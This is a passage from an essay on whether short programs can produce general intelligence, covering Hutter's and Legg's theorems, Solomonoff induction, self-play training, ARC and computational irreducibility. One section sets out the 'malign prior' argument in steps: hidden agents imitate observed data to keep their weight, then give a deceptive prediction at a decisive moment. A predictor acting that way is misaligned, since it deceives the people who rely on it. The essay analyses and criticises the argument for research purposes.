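where $t_p(x)$ is the program's time limit, $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to work out that limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that don't depend on $x$. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of *n* by *n* numbers. The usual method takes about 2*n*^3 steps. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only about *n*^2 log *n*. But if one does, and someone could prove it, Hutter's algorithm is already at most five times slower on large tables.

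Hutter's algorithm consists of the slow program plus a fixed search routine, so it is hardly longer than the slow program. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a problem is also among the shortest that provably solve it. A longer program might save a fixed number of steps, but it can't be fundamentally faster on large inputs.

That fixed number of steps, $c_p$, makes the algorithm useless in practice. It doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. A proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would already make $c_p$ more than 10^302 steps, and real proofs that a program is correct are much longer. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns against theory that leaves constants out. He adds that people have applied Levin search successfully by handling it with care, and he expects the same to be possible for his algorithm.

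Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, independently reached a result much like Hutter's. He constructed an algorithm that is, in the long run, about as intelligent as any other, and suggested that the human mind works similarly. But he too says that the obvious versions are useless because of "enormous constants of inefficiency".

### Every predictor fails on some short sequence

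Solomonoff induction is short and learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute it. Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as general and still be short. To make the task as easy as possible, he allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, as long as it always gives an answer. It counts as having learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, however late that point comes.

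Every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, because the predictor can contain the program for that sequence. A very short predictor can also learn some very complicated sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that begins with a billion random bits and continues with zeros forever. It is wrong about half the time during the first billion bits and makes no errors after that.

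No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, though. Given any predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the empty string, and make the first bit the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run it on the sequence so far, and make the next bit the opposite of its new prediction.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. For example, if it starts by predicting 0 and then always expects the last bit to repeat, the sequence is 101010 and so on.

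A slightly better predictor would learn that pattern. Suppose it looks at the last two bits, finds the most recent earlier place where the same two bits occurred, and predicts whatever came next there. If there is no such place, it predicts 0. This predictor soon learns 101010, but it has a different sequence that it always gets wrong:

| Bits so far | What came next last time | Prediction | Actual next bit |
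|---|---|---|---|
| none | no earlier case | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | no earlier case | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | no earlier case | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | no earlier case | 0 | 1 |
| 11101 | no earlier case | 0 | 1 |
| 111011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1110111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11101110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence, which begins 111011100, looks irregular but has a short description. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and instructions to repeatedly run it and output the opposite bit. Those instructions take the same number of bits, c, for every predictor, so the sequence's description length is at most the predictor's plus c.

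Legg's main theorem has a short proof. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits. It doesn't learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a description length of more than n bits. But describing that sequence takes at most c bits more than the predictor, so the predictor must be longer than n − c bits. If c were 100, a predictor that learns every sequence with a description length of up to a million bits would have to be more than 999,900 bits long.

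Letting the predictor give probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help. We can then choose whichever bit it gives the lower probability, and it does no better than a coin toss. The theorem also gives another proof that Solomonoff induction is not computable. If it were, its short program would be a predictor that learns everything, which the theorem rules out.

### What the extra length contains

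Legg also showed that a predictor needs hardly more than n bits to learn every sequence that some program of up to n bits generates. Some number h of these programs print forever, and the rest stop or get stuck without printing anything more. The predictor has h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first of those h whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and the predictor settles on one that generates the sequence.

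There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so writing down h takes about n + 1 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The rest of the predictor has the same length for every n, so nearly all of a large predictor of this type is the single number h, which determines which programs run forever, much like the digits of Ω in Chaitin's model of evolution. That number contains no knowledge of faces, grammar or physics. The theorem sets the same minimum length for any other design, but an engineer who wanted a machine to understand the world would be unlikely to fill it with such a number.

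The engineer also couldn't calculate h in general. Legg proved that when n is large enough, no predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of up to n bits. Suppose we have a set of axioms and rules from which no falsehood can be proved, and a program that searches all the proofs for one showing that some predictor learns all these sequences. If the program finds such a proof, it prints the predictor. The program contains the axioms and rules, some fixed code and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of the predictor. But by the main theorem, any such predictor needs a description of about n bits, which is far longer when n is large. So for large n the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists.

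This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any such system leaves some truths unproved. Legg estimates that it applies from an n of roughly 1,000, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The proof supports that conclusion less than it may seem to, because it shows only that nobody can prove one extremely strong property of a predictor. People might still prove many weaker properties of the same program, such as that it learns a large and useful class of sequences.

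### What the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case. A predictor fails the test if it misses a single sequence of up to n bits, even if that sequence never occurs in nature. The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar weakness when used to argue against evolution, because they average over landscapes that a universe like ours would not produce.

People also fail the test. If a computer can in principle simulate a human brain, the brain has a finite description, and the person would wrongly predict every term of some computable sequence. Nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent. Such a failure also has little effect on a predictor's score under Legg and Hutter's definition. The sequence that defeats a 1,000-bit predictor could have a description of just over 1,000 bits, and an environment with a description that long has a weight below $2^{-1000}$.

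Legg's paper also contains a result in the other direction, which matters more for the existence claim. A single short predictor learns every sequence, however long its description, that doesn't take extremely long to compute. Some program must produce the sequence and eventually take fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It discards those that don't match the data, then takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and predicts that program's next bit. For any sequence that meets the time condition, it ends up relying on a program that predicts the sequence correctly.

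The sequence built to defeat this predictor does not contradict this, because computing it requires running the predictor, which takes more than 2^n steps. Legg attributes the whole difficulty to sequences that require such extreme amounts of computation.

Simulating our world doesn't seem to take more computation than the 2^n limit allows. A program could simulate the Earth from its beginning and then print what a camera records. By the earlier estimate, updating every atom for four billion years takes about 10^82 updates, and 2^n passes that number after only 273 bits of data. Each later bit would take little computation by comparison. If physics takes more computation to simulate than this, we can replace 2^n with a faster-growing limit such as 2^(2^n), which barely lengthens the predictor. So if our universe follows computable laws without real randomness, some short program would eventually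 predict the camera's output perfectly.

This predictor would be useless in practice. To predict the 101st bit, it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total, which would take a million modern chips about 2 × 10^32 years. It could also make an enormous number of mistakes before it starts predicting correctly.

With realistic limits on computing power, a sequence can be hard to predict even if producing it takes little computation. In the game of matching pennies, one player tries to choose the same side of a coin as the other. A program playing this role would lose every round to an opponent with a copy of it and slightly more computing time, because the opponent could run the copy and choose the opposite side. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, since reversing a bit takes almost no computation.

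Legg's theorem rules out a short, computable and fully universal predictor, but it sets no minimum length for a program that predicts as well as a person. An engineer would like to know how short a program can be if it has to predict ordinary data well, from a reasonable amount of experience, on a computer that someone could build. Legg suggests limiting both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and taking the speed of learning into account, but he says this makes the analysis much harder.

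### A civilisation as a predictor

Yudkowsky's 400-bit program that grows into an intergalactic civilisation looks like a counterexample to Legg's theorem. We could show the civilisation a string of bits, ask for the next one and read its answer. This predictor would take 400 bits plus the bits needed to describe how to ask and how to read the answer. It seems that so many brilliant minds should be able to learn any sequence with a description of, say, a few thousand bits.

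The simulated civilisation could probably learn to predict most sequences that anyone would care about, but not all of them. A program only slightly longer than the predictor could run the same civilisation, ask it for the next bit and print the opposite of its answer. Even if the civilisation guessed what was happening, its final answer would still be wrong, because the program would print the opposite.

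Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that some 400-bit programs are extremely hard to understand, perhaps because they grow into civilisations, so the inhabitants of one such universe can't work out what all the other programs do. He guesses that even a civilisation with infinite space and time might find the longest running time of halting Turing machines only up to 15 states, or perhaps 20.

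The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows how little the theorem rules out. A program of a few hundred bits could predict far better than any human and still fail Legg's test at a length only slightly greater than its own.

### Evolved agents inside Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's mixture contains every program, so it also contains the short ones that grow into universes with inhabitants. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, argued that some of these inhabitants might deliberately influence the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller account of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

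1. Some short programs generate universes in which natural selection produces intelligent beings with goals.
2. Some of these beings work out that their universe has a very short program, and that people elsewhere may use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions.
3. They find out which part of their universe the program is likely to print as output, and take control of it.
4. They make the output match what those people have observed so far, so that their program keeps its weight in the mixture.
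5. At a decisive moment, they output a prediction that leads the people to do what they want.

The program that contains these beings can affect predictions only if it is not much longer than a program that predicts the same data by modelling their true source. The second program might simulate our own universe, but it also has to specify which of the countless things in that universe the data come from, such as a certain camera on a certain planet, and that takes many bits. The beings' program can leave out most of these bits, because the beings would imitate only observers who make important decisions with Solomonoff's method. Xu guesses that perhaps one universe in a million to a billion uses a version of the method that favours the beings' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save 30 to 40 bits.

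Xu also estimates the length of a program that generates such beings. Conway's Game of Life takes about 4 bytes in a suitable language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the rule that picks out the output, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The 8-byte allowance is the weakest part of the estimate. It describes an 8-by-8 square of cells, and Xu's evidence that such a small pattern could lead to intelligent life is that a 10-cell pattern grows forever and a 12-cell pattern in a related game copies itself. Neither is known to evolve anything. The top of his range is safer, because 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits and a seed for a history with odds of one in 10^1000 took only about 3,300 bits.

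An obvious objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then starts to cheat must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the program needs to contain only the beings' physics and a starting state, because the beings themselves decide to cheat. This extends the existence claim, since a few hundred or thousand bits must now produce intentions as well as intelligence.

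The most detailed dispute is about step 3. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the beings can't learn which part of their universe becomes output, because the rule for output has no effect on anything they can observe. In one example, the rule has 80 parts with three options each, which gives 3^80 (about 10^38) possibilities that all look equally likely, so intelligence doesn't help the beings guess. Christiano answered that the honest program has the same problem, since hardly any output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth. The beings could also prepare for many rules at once by arranging matter in clumps the size of stars, controlling the most energetic events in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras. His critic replied that beings who know so little about the rule would have no good reason to try.

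I think that reply matters less than Christiano's comparison with the honest program. If both programs need a lucky output rule, the comparison depends on which program has more suitable rules, and neither side has a way to count them.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* raises a different difficulty. The beings have to understand someone's use of Solomonoff induction well enough to control it, although they have less computing power than it requires. A commenter there thinks such a gap is common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. But Solomonoff induction needs more computing power than any computer has, so the beings could only approximate its predictions.

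In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. Solomonoff's method treats the predictor as outside the world, so it doesn't include the assumption, which people make about themselves, that its data come from a robot or a brain and not from the inside of a star. The method can therefore favour an explanation in which somebody chose to imitate a decision-maker more than we would.

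Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The beings' universe has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take too many bits. The beings must care a great deal about other universes, have vast computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want something else. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the theory that somebody is about to interfere becomes less likely.

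The limit on wrong guesses also constrains any simulated beings. If a K-bit program generates our data, Solomonoff's method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most K times, whatever they do. That would be reassuring for a weather forecast but less so for an irreversible decision, where a single wrong prediction might cause lasting harm.

Wyeth guesses that the method probably isn't dangerous "in practice". Any real machine would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to that approximation. A limit on running time would exclude most programs that simulate universes, including the one that accurately simulates ours. But a commenter on Wyeth's post warns that a search limited in this way may find a more efficient predictor, and another asks how anyone would know that this predictor had no goals of its own.

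## Short training code and large learned models

The short predictors of Hutter and Legg are useless in practice because they take far too long to run. People do run the short programs used in machine learning. A training program typically starts with a neural network whose connections have random strengths and adjusts those strengths until the network does well at some task. The code takes up much less space than the network it produces. Whether modern AI therefore directly confirms the existence claim depends on what else went into the training.

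### What goes into a trained model

A trained network consists mostly of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Its description length obeys a bound much like the one for a closed universe:

$$K(\text{model}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{seed}) + O(1)$$

The proof is the same as before, since a program that contains all three can rerun the training and print the parameters. The code includes every setting, such as the number of training steps. The seed, usually less than a hundred bits long, feeds a pseudo-random generator that supplies the starting strengths and the order of the data. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an exact rerun also needs a fixed order of addition. Fixing this order may slow the training but hardly lengthens the description.

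For a language model, the training data take up far more space than anything else. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. At about four characters per token, and one bit per character when well compressed, the text takes up roughly 390 billion bits. A training program of 10,000 lines, at Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, takes up only 2 million bits.

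The bound is true but uninformative here, because it is larger than the length of a plain list of the parameters. At 16 bits each, 3 billion parameters take 48 billion bits, which is still eight times the size of the uncompressed human genome.

People wrote the text that language models are trained on, and evolution produced those people. A language model is therefore a poor example of a short program generating intelligence, since most of what went into it came from existing minds. It isn't evidence against the claim that such programs exist either, because a short program that can generate a universe with people in it also generates their books and any models they train on them. But in that case physics and natural selection produce the intelligence, and the success of the training code adds nothing to the argument. A cleaner test is to remove the human data and see what the code can still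 produce.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, passed this test for chess, shogi and Go. It had the rules of each game but no record of any game that people had played. Its network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Training goes like this:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead through possible continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which ones to explore.
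2. The training code adjusts the network so that its first impression of each position comes closer to the search's conclusion and to the actual result of the game.
3. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The data term in the bound disappears because the program generates all its own games. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the finished network is still vastly larger than the program because it stores what the program worked out during training, which avoids recomputing it at every move.

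This is more than the existence claim needs, because a short program produced superhuman play within days on existing computers. But a chess network only plays chess, while Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments.

Games are also unusually well suited to the method. The rules of chess describe the whole environment in a page or so, and simulating a game takes so little compute that a computer can run millions of them. The result is never in dispute, and a program that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. A program that had to learn medicine this way would need a simulated patient, and nobody knows how to write one that is accurate and also takes little compute to run.

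### Self-play outside games

Many researchers have since tried to extend self-play to other subjects. The simplest approach is to have a language model write problems for itself, attempt them, and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. According to Cowsik and colleagues, work from 2025 and 2026 has applied self-play to reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Most such systems start from a language model already trained on human text. Even if the problems are new, the model learned to write sensible ones from that text, so the data term is no smaller. Cowsik and colleagues mention one exception, a 2024 system for formal mathematics by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, which started from scratch.

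Cowsik and colleagues themselves started with two networks whose parameters were random. One, the generator, writes short computer programs. The other, the learner, tries to predict the output of those programs byte by byte. The programming language has eight basic instructions and resembles the one in the BFF soup, and it can express any computation. In each round:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
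2. A simulated computer runs them, giving each some random input, and records the bytes they print.
3. The training code adjusts the learner so that it predicts those bytes better.
4. The training code adjusts the generator to favour programs that were useful to the learner.

The batch also includes successful programs from earlier rounds and mutated versions of them.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as useful. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. They settled on

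$$r = \left|\,\nabla L(y)\cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{earlier}} - \theta_{\text{now}})\right|$$

where $y$ is the program's output and $\nabla L(y)$ describes how the learner's errors on $y$ would respond to a small change in each of its parameters. The parameters now are $\theta_{\text{now}}$, and $\theta_{\text{earlier}}$ is what they were halfway through the training so far. $P$ adjusts for the size of the steps that the training code takes. The reward is large when learning from $y$ would move the parameters along the same line as the learner's recent progress. If the learner has already mastered a pattern, $\nabla L(y)$ is close to zero. If the output is noise, it should point in some unrelated direction. Both cases earn little.

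The researchers then tested the learner on English text, computer code, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as the researchers used more computation for self-play. The learner could also learn some new tasks from examples. After seeing enough strings paired with their reverses, it reversed new strings almost perfectly. With addition, it began to get the lower half of each answer's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half after about eight.

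A comparison with random programs suggests that the choice of programs mattered a lot. In one set of runs, the researchers drew programs at random from a fixed distribution that favours short ones, much as Solomonoff's method does, and the learner improved far more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, they found some that print evenly spaced numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that print the Fibonacci sequence or the powers of a number. The self-play generator was writing both of those kinds within 512 rounds, while random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Having every program available in principle is therefore of limited use without a way to find the good ones, as the examples of the 100 switches and the combination lock also showed about selection.

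The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. A list of 25 million parameters takes up 400 million bits, while a 10,000-line program that generated them would take up 2 million. By that count, the learner's description is 200 times shorter than its parameter list. The learner is a modest general predictor rather than a chess player.

The program includes some human guidance. The researchers chose the reward after trying several others at small scale, and they set four training parameters by checking which values gave the best predictions of web text and DNA. These choices add very little to the program's length, since four numbers and a formula fit on a line or two. But someone with access to natural data had to make them, and a program can be hard to find even if it is short.

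A more serious limit concerns knowledge. Cowsik and colleagues divide what a predictor can learn into universal structure, which turns up in many kinds of data, and contingent information, which concerns one particular world. They suggest a formula that amounts to

$$\text{error} = e_0 + a\,n^{-p} + b\,c^{-q} + d\,u^{-r}$$

where $n$ is the size of the network, $c$ is the amount of contingent information available to it, $u$ is the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase only $u$. It could teach a network that sequences often repeat or nest inside one another, but no amount of it would reveal the capital of France.

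The error in these experiments fell about as fast as it does in networks trained directly on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously take this to mean that universal structure accounts for an important part of what networks learn in ordinary training. However, the formula is only a proposal that fits the results. A similar rate of improvement also doesn't mean similar skill, because the contingent term doesn't shrink and the error levels off at a higher value. Training on sentences from artificial grammars, which people designed to resemble language, gave better results than self-play on text and code but worse results on images, music and speech.

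### Cellular automata as a first lesson

Lee and colleagues trained models on computed data before human text, rather than replacing human text with it. The data came from cellular automata on a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. Each automaton's rule is a small neural network with random parameters, so every sequence follows a different rule, and a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. They discarded sequences that an ordinary compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too predictable.

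They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text. In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way finished with about 6% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) than one trained only on text. It also reached the text-only model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. In another experiment, training first on the automata data prepared a model better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, nearly ten times as much data.

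The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, where a model had 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Simpler automata worked better for computer code, and more complex ones worked better for mathematics and web text.

A program of a few pages could generate all the automata, so this benefit comes from data with a very short description. The data works somewhat like the genome, which gives a brain a head start on learning without containing what it learns. But the 3-billion-parameter experiment used about 600 times as many text tokens as automaton tokens, and the model's knowledge of the world came entirely from the text.

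Some "synthetic" or non-linguistic data do not count as short in this sense. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares cellular automata with artificial grammars, music and protein sequences as a first stage of training, with random numbers as the control. Of these four, only the automata come from a short program that uses nothing produced by life or minds. The grammars take their rules from a large collection of English sentences that linguists had analysed by hand, people composed the music, and evolution produced the proteins.

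### Searching for learning rules

In all these experiments, people wrote the learning procedure. They trained their networks by gradient descent, which researchers took decades to develop into its modern form. If selection can find a similar procedure from simple parts, that is some evidence that good learning rules are short and not too rare.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes such a search. It starts with a population of empty programs, changes them at random and periodically selects those that perform best on given tasks. In the first experiment, the tasks were to imitate "teacher" neural networks with random parameters, and evolution discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. This result is perhaps less surprising because neural networks had produced the answers. The researchers then reduced this bias by having the programs tell two kinds of object apart in photographs and by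 allowing a larger set of operations.

Some searches also started from an existing algorithm instead of an empty program. When a task required the model to avoid fitting the training examples too closely, the search produced something like dropout, which randomly ignores parts of the network during training. When learning had to be fast, it produced a step size that shrinks over time. Human researchers use both techniques.

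As with Lenski and his colleagues' digital organisms, people had chosen the operations and tasks for the search, and partly successful programs scored better than useless ones. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) describes a trade-off in how much a designer specifies. The designer can specify almost nothing and hope that evolution emerges, specify how programs reproduce and what they must achieve, or write the learning algorithm by hand. Making fewer assumptions means fewer mistakes that hold the system back, but it requires far more computation, most of which produces nothing interesting. Hannun wrote that, as of 2021, evolutionary algorithms had led to only limited improvements in the best machine-learning systems.

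In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published a stronger result in *Nature*, a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. Many simulated agents learned in many environments under the same rule, while an outer process adjusted the rule to improve their results. The discovered rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it.

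That result gives the theory claim only limited support, because a learning rule can outperform human-designed ones without being a compact theory of learning. This rule is itself a neural network that takes in an agent's experience and outputs targets for the agent to learn to match. Researchers can experiment on it and may find patterns in what it does, but they cannot read a principle from it as they could from a line of algebra.

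AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produces readable code. It keeps a collection of programs, uses a large language model to suggest changes to them, tests the results automatically and keeps the programs that score well. It has found better algorithms for several mathematical and engineering problems, including multiplying certain matrices (tables of numbers). The cycle resembles natural selection, but the changes come from a model with billions of parameters, trained on a great deal of human text and code. In Avida, a mutation is a random change of instruction, which takes a line of code to specify. A full description of AlphaEvolve has to include the language model, so its successes are little evidence of what a short program can do unaided.

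Systems like AlphaEvolve could still matter for the theory claim. If one found a page of code that learned as well as a person does, that code would be a compact learner, even if the system that found it was large. The people who discovered natural selection also have long descriptions, and nobody treats that as an objection to the theory.

### How much code general intelligence needs

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and a set of puzzles called ARC, expects artificial general intelligence to need very little code. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview, he predicts a codebase of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large knowledge base. The notes to the interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), list a chapter on whether artificial general intelligence could fit in 10,000 lines.

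Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is trying to replace neural networks with programs made of symbols. According to Summify, it aims to find the shortest program that explains the data, because the shortest explanation is the most likely to hold for new cases. Solomonoff's method also favours short programs, and it raises the same problem of how to find them. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system that builds each new program from a library of reusable parts and adds any useful new parts it discovers. Summify reports that Chollet gives the approach a 10% to 15% chance of success.

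Language models already resemble what the prediction describes. The core of a model's training code is short enough to read in an afternoon, and it operates on a large store of knowledge, the text. If the knowledge base may be any size and come from anywhere, 10,000 lines is not a bold figure. Chollet's more interesting claim is that the right code would need much less data and experience than current systems do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which takes into account what was built into a system and how much experience it has had. By that standard, a system trained on most of the Internet gets less credit for answering a question than one that worked out the answer from three examples.

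ARC puzzles are designed to measure this. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and must supply the missing half of a new pair. The rules involve simple ideas, such as objects and counting, and need no learned facts. Summify reports that language models at first scored under 10%, even as they grew far larger.

In 2025 several very small networks did much better than that. Some had only a few million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and solved a substantial minority of the puzzles in the first ARC set. They passed a draft answer through the same network many times, improving it on each pass. Another network, smaller still, had no training before it saw a puzzle. It searched for the shortest description of that one puzzle, including the missing grid, which is close to what Chollet recommends.

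The best large models score far higher. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first set of puzzles. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve them, but almost every model failed at them when the version was released in March 2026. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

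The small networks show that these puzzles require less machinery than people had assumed. They don't show the same for general intelligence, because they can only solve grid puzzles, and most were also trained on many puzzles of the same type. The large models' scores show that Chollet's approach isn't the only way to do well on his own test, though they don't rule it out. Astra's two scores even lend his approach some support, since changing the surrounding software made a large difference. But that software was managing an enormous trained model, and nobody has shown that it would achieve much without one.

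### Pretraining and evolution

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, has no obvious counterpart in the life of an animal. In 2025 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that real intelligence requires learning from the consequences of one's actions, as animals do, whereas language models learn to imitate what people say. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, replied that animals don't start from scratch either. A colt that walks within hours of birth relies on what evolution built into it. We can't rerun evolution, so he regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute.

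AlphaZero fits Sutton's picture, since it learned entirely from the results of its own play. But it started from the rules of a game, and nobody has an equivalent set of rules for the world. Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is reasonable as a description of pretraining's purpose, which is to supply a starting point that would otherwise take far too much computation to reach. But the two starting points differ in kind. A genome is much too small to list the brain's connections, so an animal inherits rules for growth and learning, plus some ready-made skills. Pretraining sets every connection in the network directly and also stores facts there.

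Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to people who expect AI systems to become far more capable very suddenly, because human abilities did so after a long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. Without culture, an animal's learning is lost when it dies. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genome, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. By his estimate, passing on even one part in 10,000 of what people learned was enough for culture to advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

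AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result. They don't train a network for a billion steps, make one small change to its design, delete everything it learned and repeat. Pope sees no reason to expect a comparable jump in AI, because there is no comparable waste for a new process to exploit. He accepts that progress could still become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

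Others find the two-level picture more useful. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a slow outer process that trains a fast inner one. The outer process learns very little from each trial. A company that goes bankrupt after millions of decisions gets one bit of feedback, which doesn't show which decisions were to blame. But survival can't be faked for long, so the outer process can correct an inner one that learns quickly but sometimes learns the wrong thing. Pain partly serves this purpose in people by overruling plans that would damage the body. The search for the reinforcement-learning rule published in *Nature* also had this structure, and its outer process evaluated the rule by how well the agents ended up performing. So some AI research resembles evolution, although the training of a typical language model does not.

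Pope's argument doesn't undermine the existence claim, which is about what a short program can generate, because evolution's wastefulness affects only the running time. It is more relevant to Chollet's prediction of 10,000 lines. Pope thinks humans can do so many things because people spent thousands of years adding to what the next generation could learn from, much of which we now call science, rather than because of a small improvement in the brain's design. If he is right, a short program that learned as efficiently as a human child would, on its own, know about as much as a child raised without books or teachers. To do more, it would need a large knowledge base like the one in Chollet's prediction, or a long time to build one itself.

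## Whether a short generator implies a compact theory

The laws of physics generate every bird, yet someone who knew only those laws could not explain why swifts have long, narrow wings and owls have broad ones. An ornithologist can explain that swifts chase insects at high speed while owls fly slowly and quietly over mice, so selection favoured different wings in each case. Her explanation is compact, but she found it by studying birds, because the equations of physics have no terms for prey or wings.

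Step 4 of the argument is that anything a short program generates has compact principles that people can find. Birds turned out to have such principles, and the theory claim is true only if intelligence has them too.

### Outcomes without a shortcut

Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that traditional science relies on shortcuts. For an idealised planet, an astronomer can use a formula to find the position on any date without tracing the path day by day. Finding where the planet will be in a thousand years takes hardly more work than finding where it will be tomorrow. Some cellular automata also allow shortcuts. If a rule produces stripes that repeat every two steps, we can tell what the millionth row looks like without computing all the rows before it.

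For other rules, there seems to be no way to find the millionth row without computing all the rows before it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. He expects it to be common because a predictor can get ahead of a system only by doing more sophisticated computations than the system does. Many systems with very simple rules can carry out any computation, so no predictor is more sophisticated than they are.

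Mathematicians have proved irreducibility for very few systems, but many others are plausibly irreducible. One candidate is rule 30, the cellular automaton from which neural networks learned nothing in the epiplexity experiments. Its rule fits on one line, and nobody knows a shorter way to get its later rows than to run it. If rule 30 is irreducible, step 4 does not hold in general, and the theory claim needs evidence specific to intelligence.

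Wolfram thinks the evidence is unfavourable to a compact theory. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) describes grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. Mutation and selection, which he also used on his growing patterns, found arrangements of the rules that make a pattern last exactly 50 steps. After 50,000 mutations, they also found grids that compute a chosen mathematical function. But he could see no mechanism in most of the results, which looked like complicated behaviour that happened to meet the goal. He concludes that people will find only "pockets" of reducibility in trained networks, and that machine learning, and probably neuroscience, will never have a general science of the traditional kind.

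However, the experiment's 50-step problem also has a simple solution, which a person can construct by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place. Mutation and selection normally find a messy solution instead. So a problem that evolution solves messily may still have a simple solution. Brains could be impossible to summarise while some other design for an intelligent machine is easy to explain.

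Irreducibility also matters less to someone who doesn't need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simplified versions of the 256 most basic cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information about each block, and checked whether a new rule could predict what remained.

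The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. We can divide its cells into blocks of three and record only whether all three cells in each block are black. Three steps later, a block will be all black only if it and both its neighbours are all black now. We can therefore predict, without simulating individual cells, that a stretch of 21 black blocks will lose one block at each end every three steps and be gone after 33 steps.

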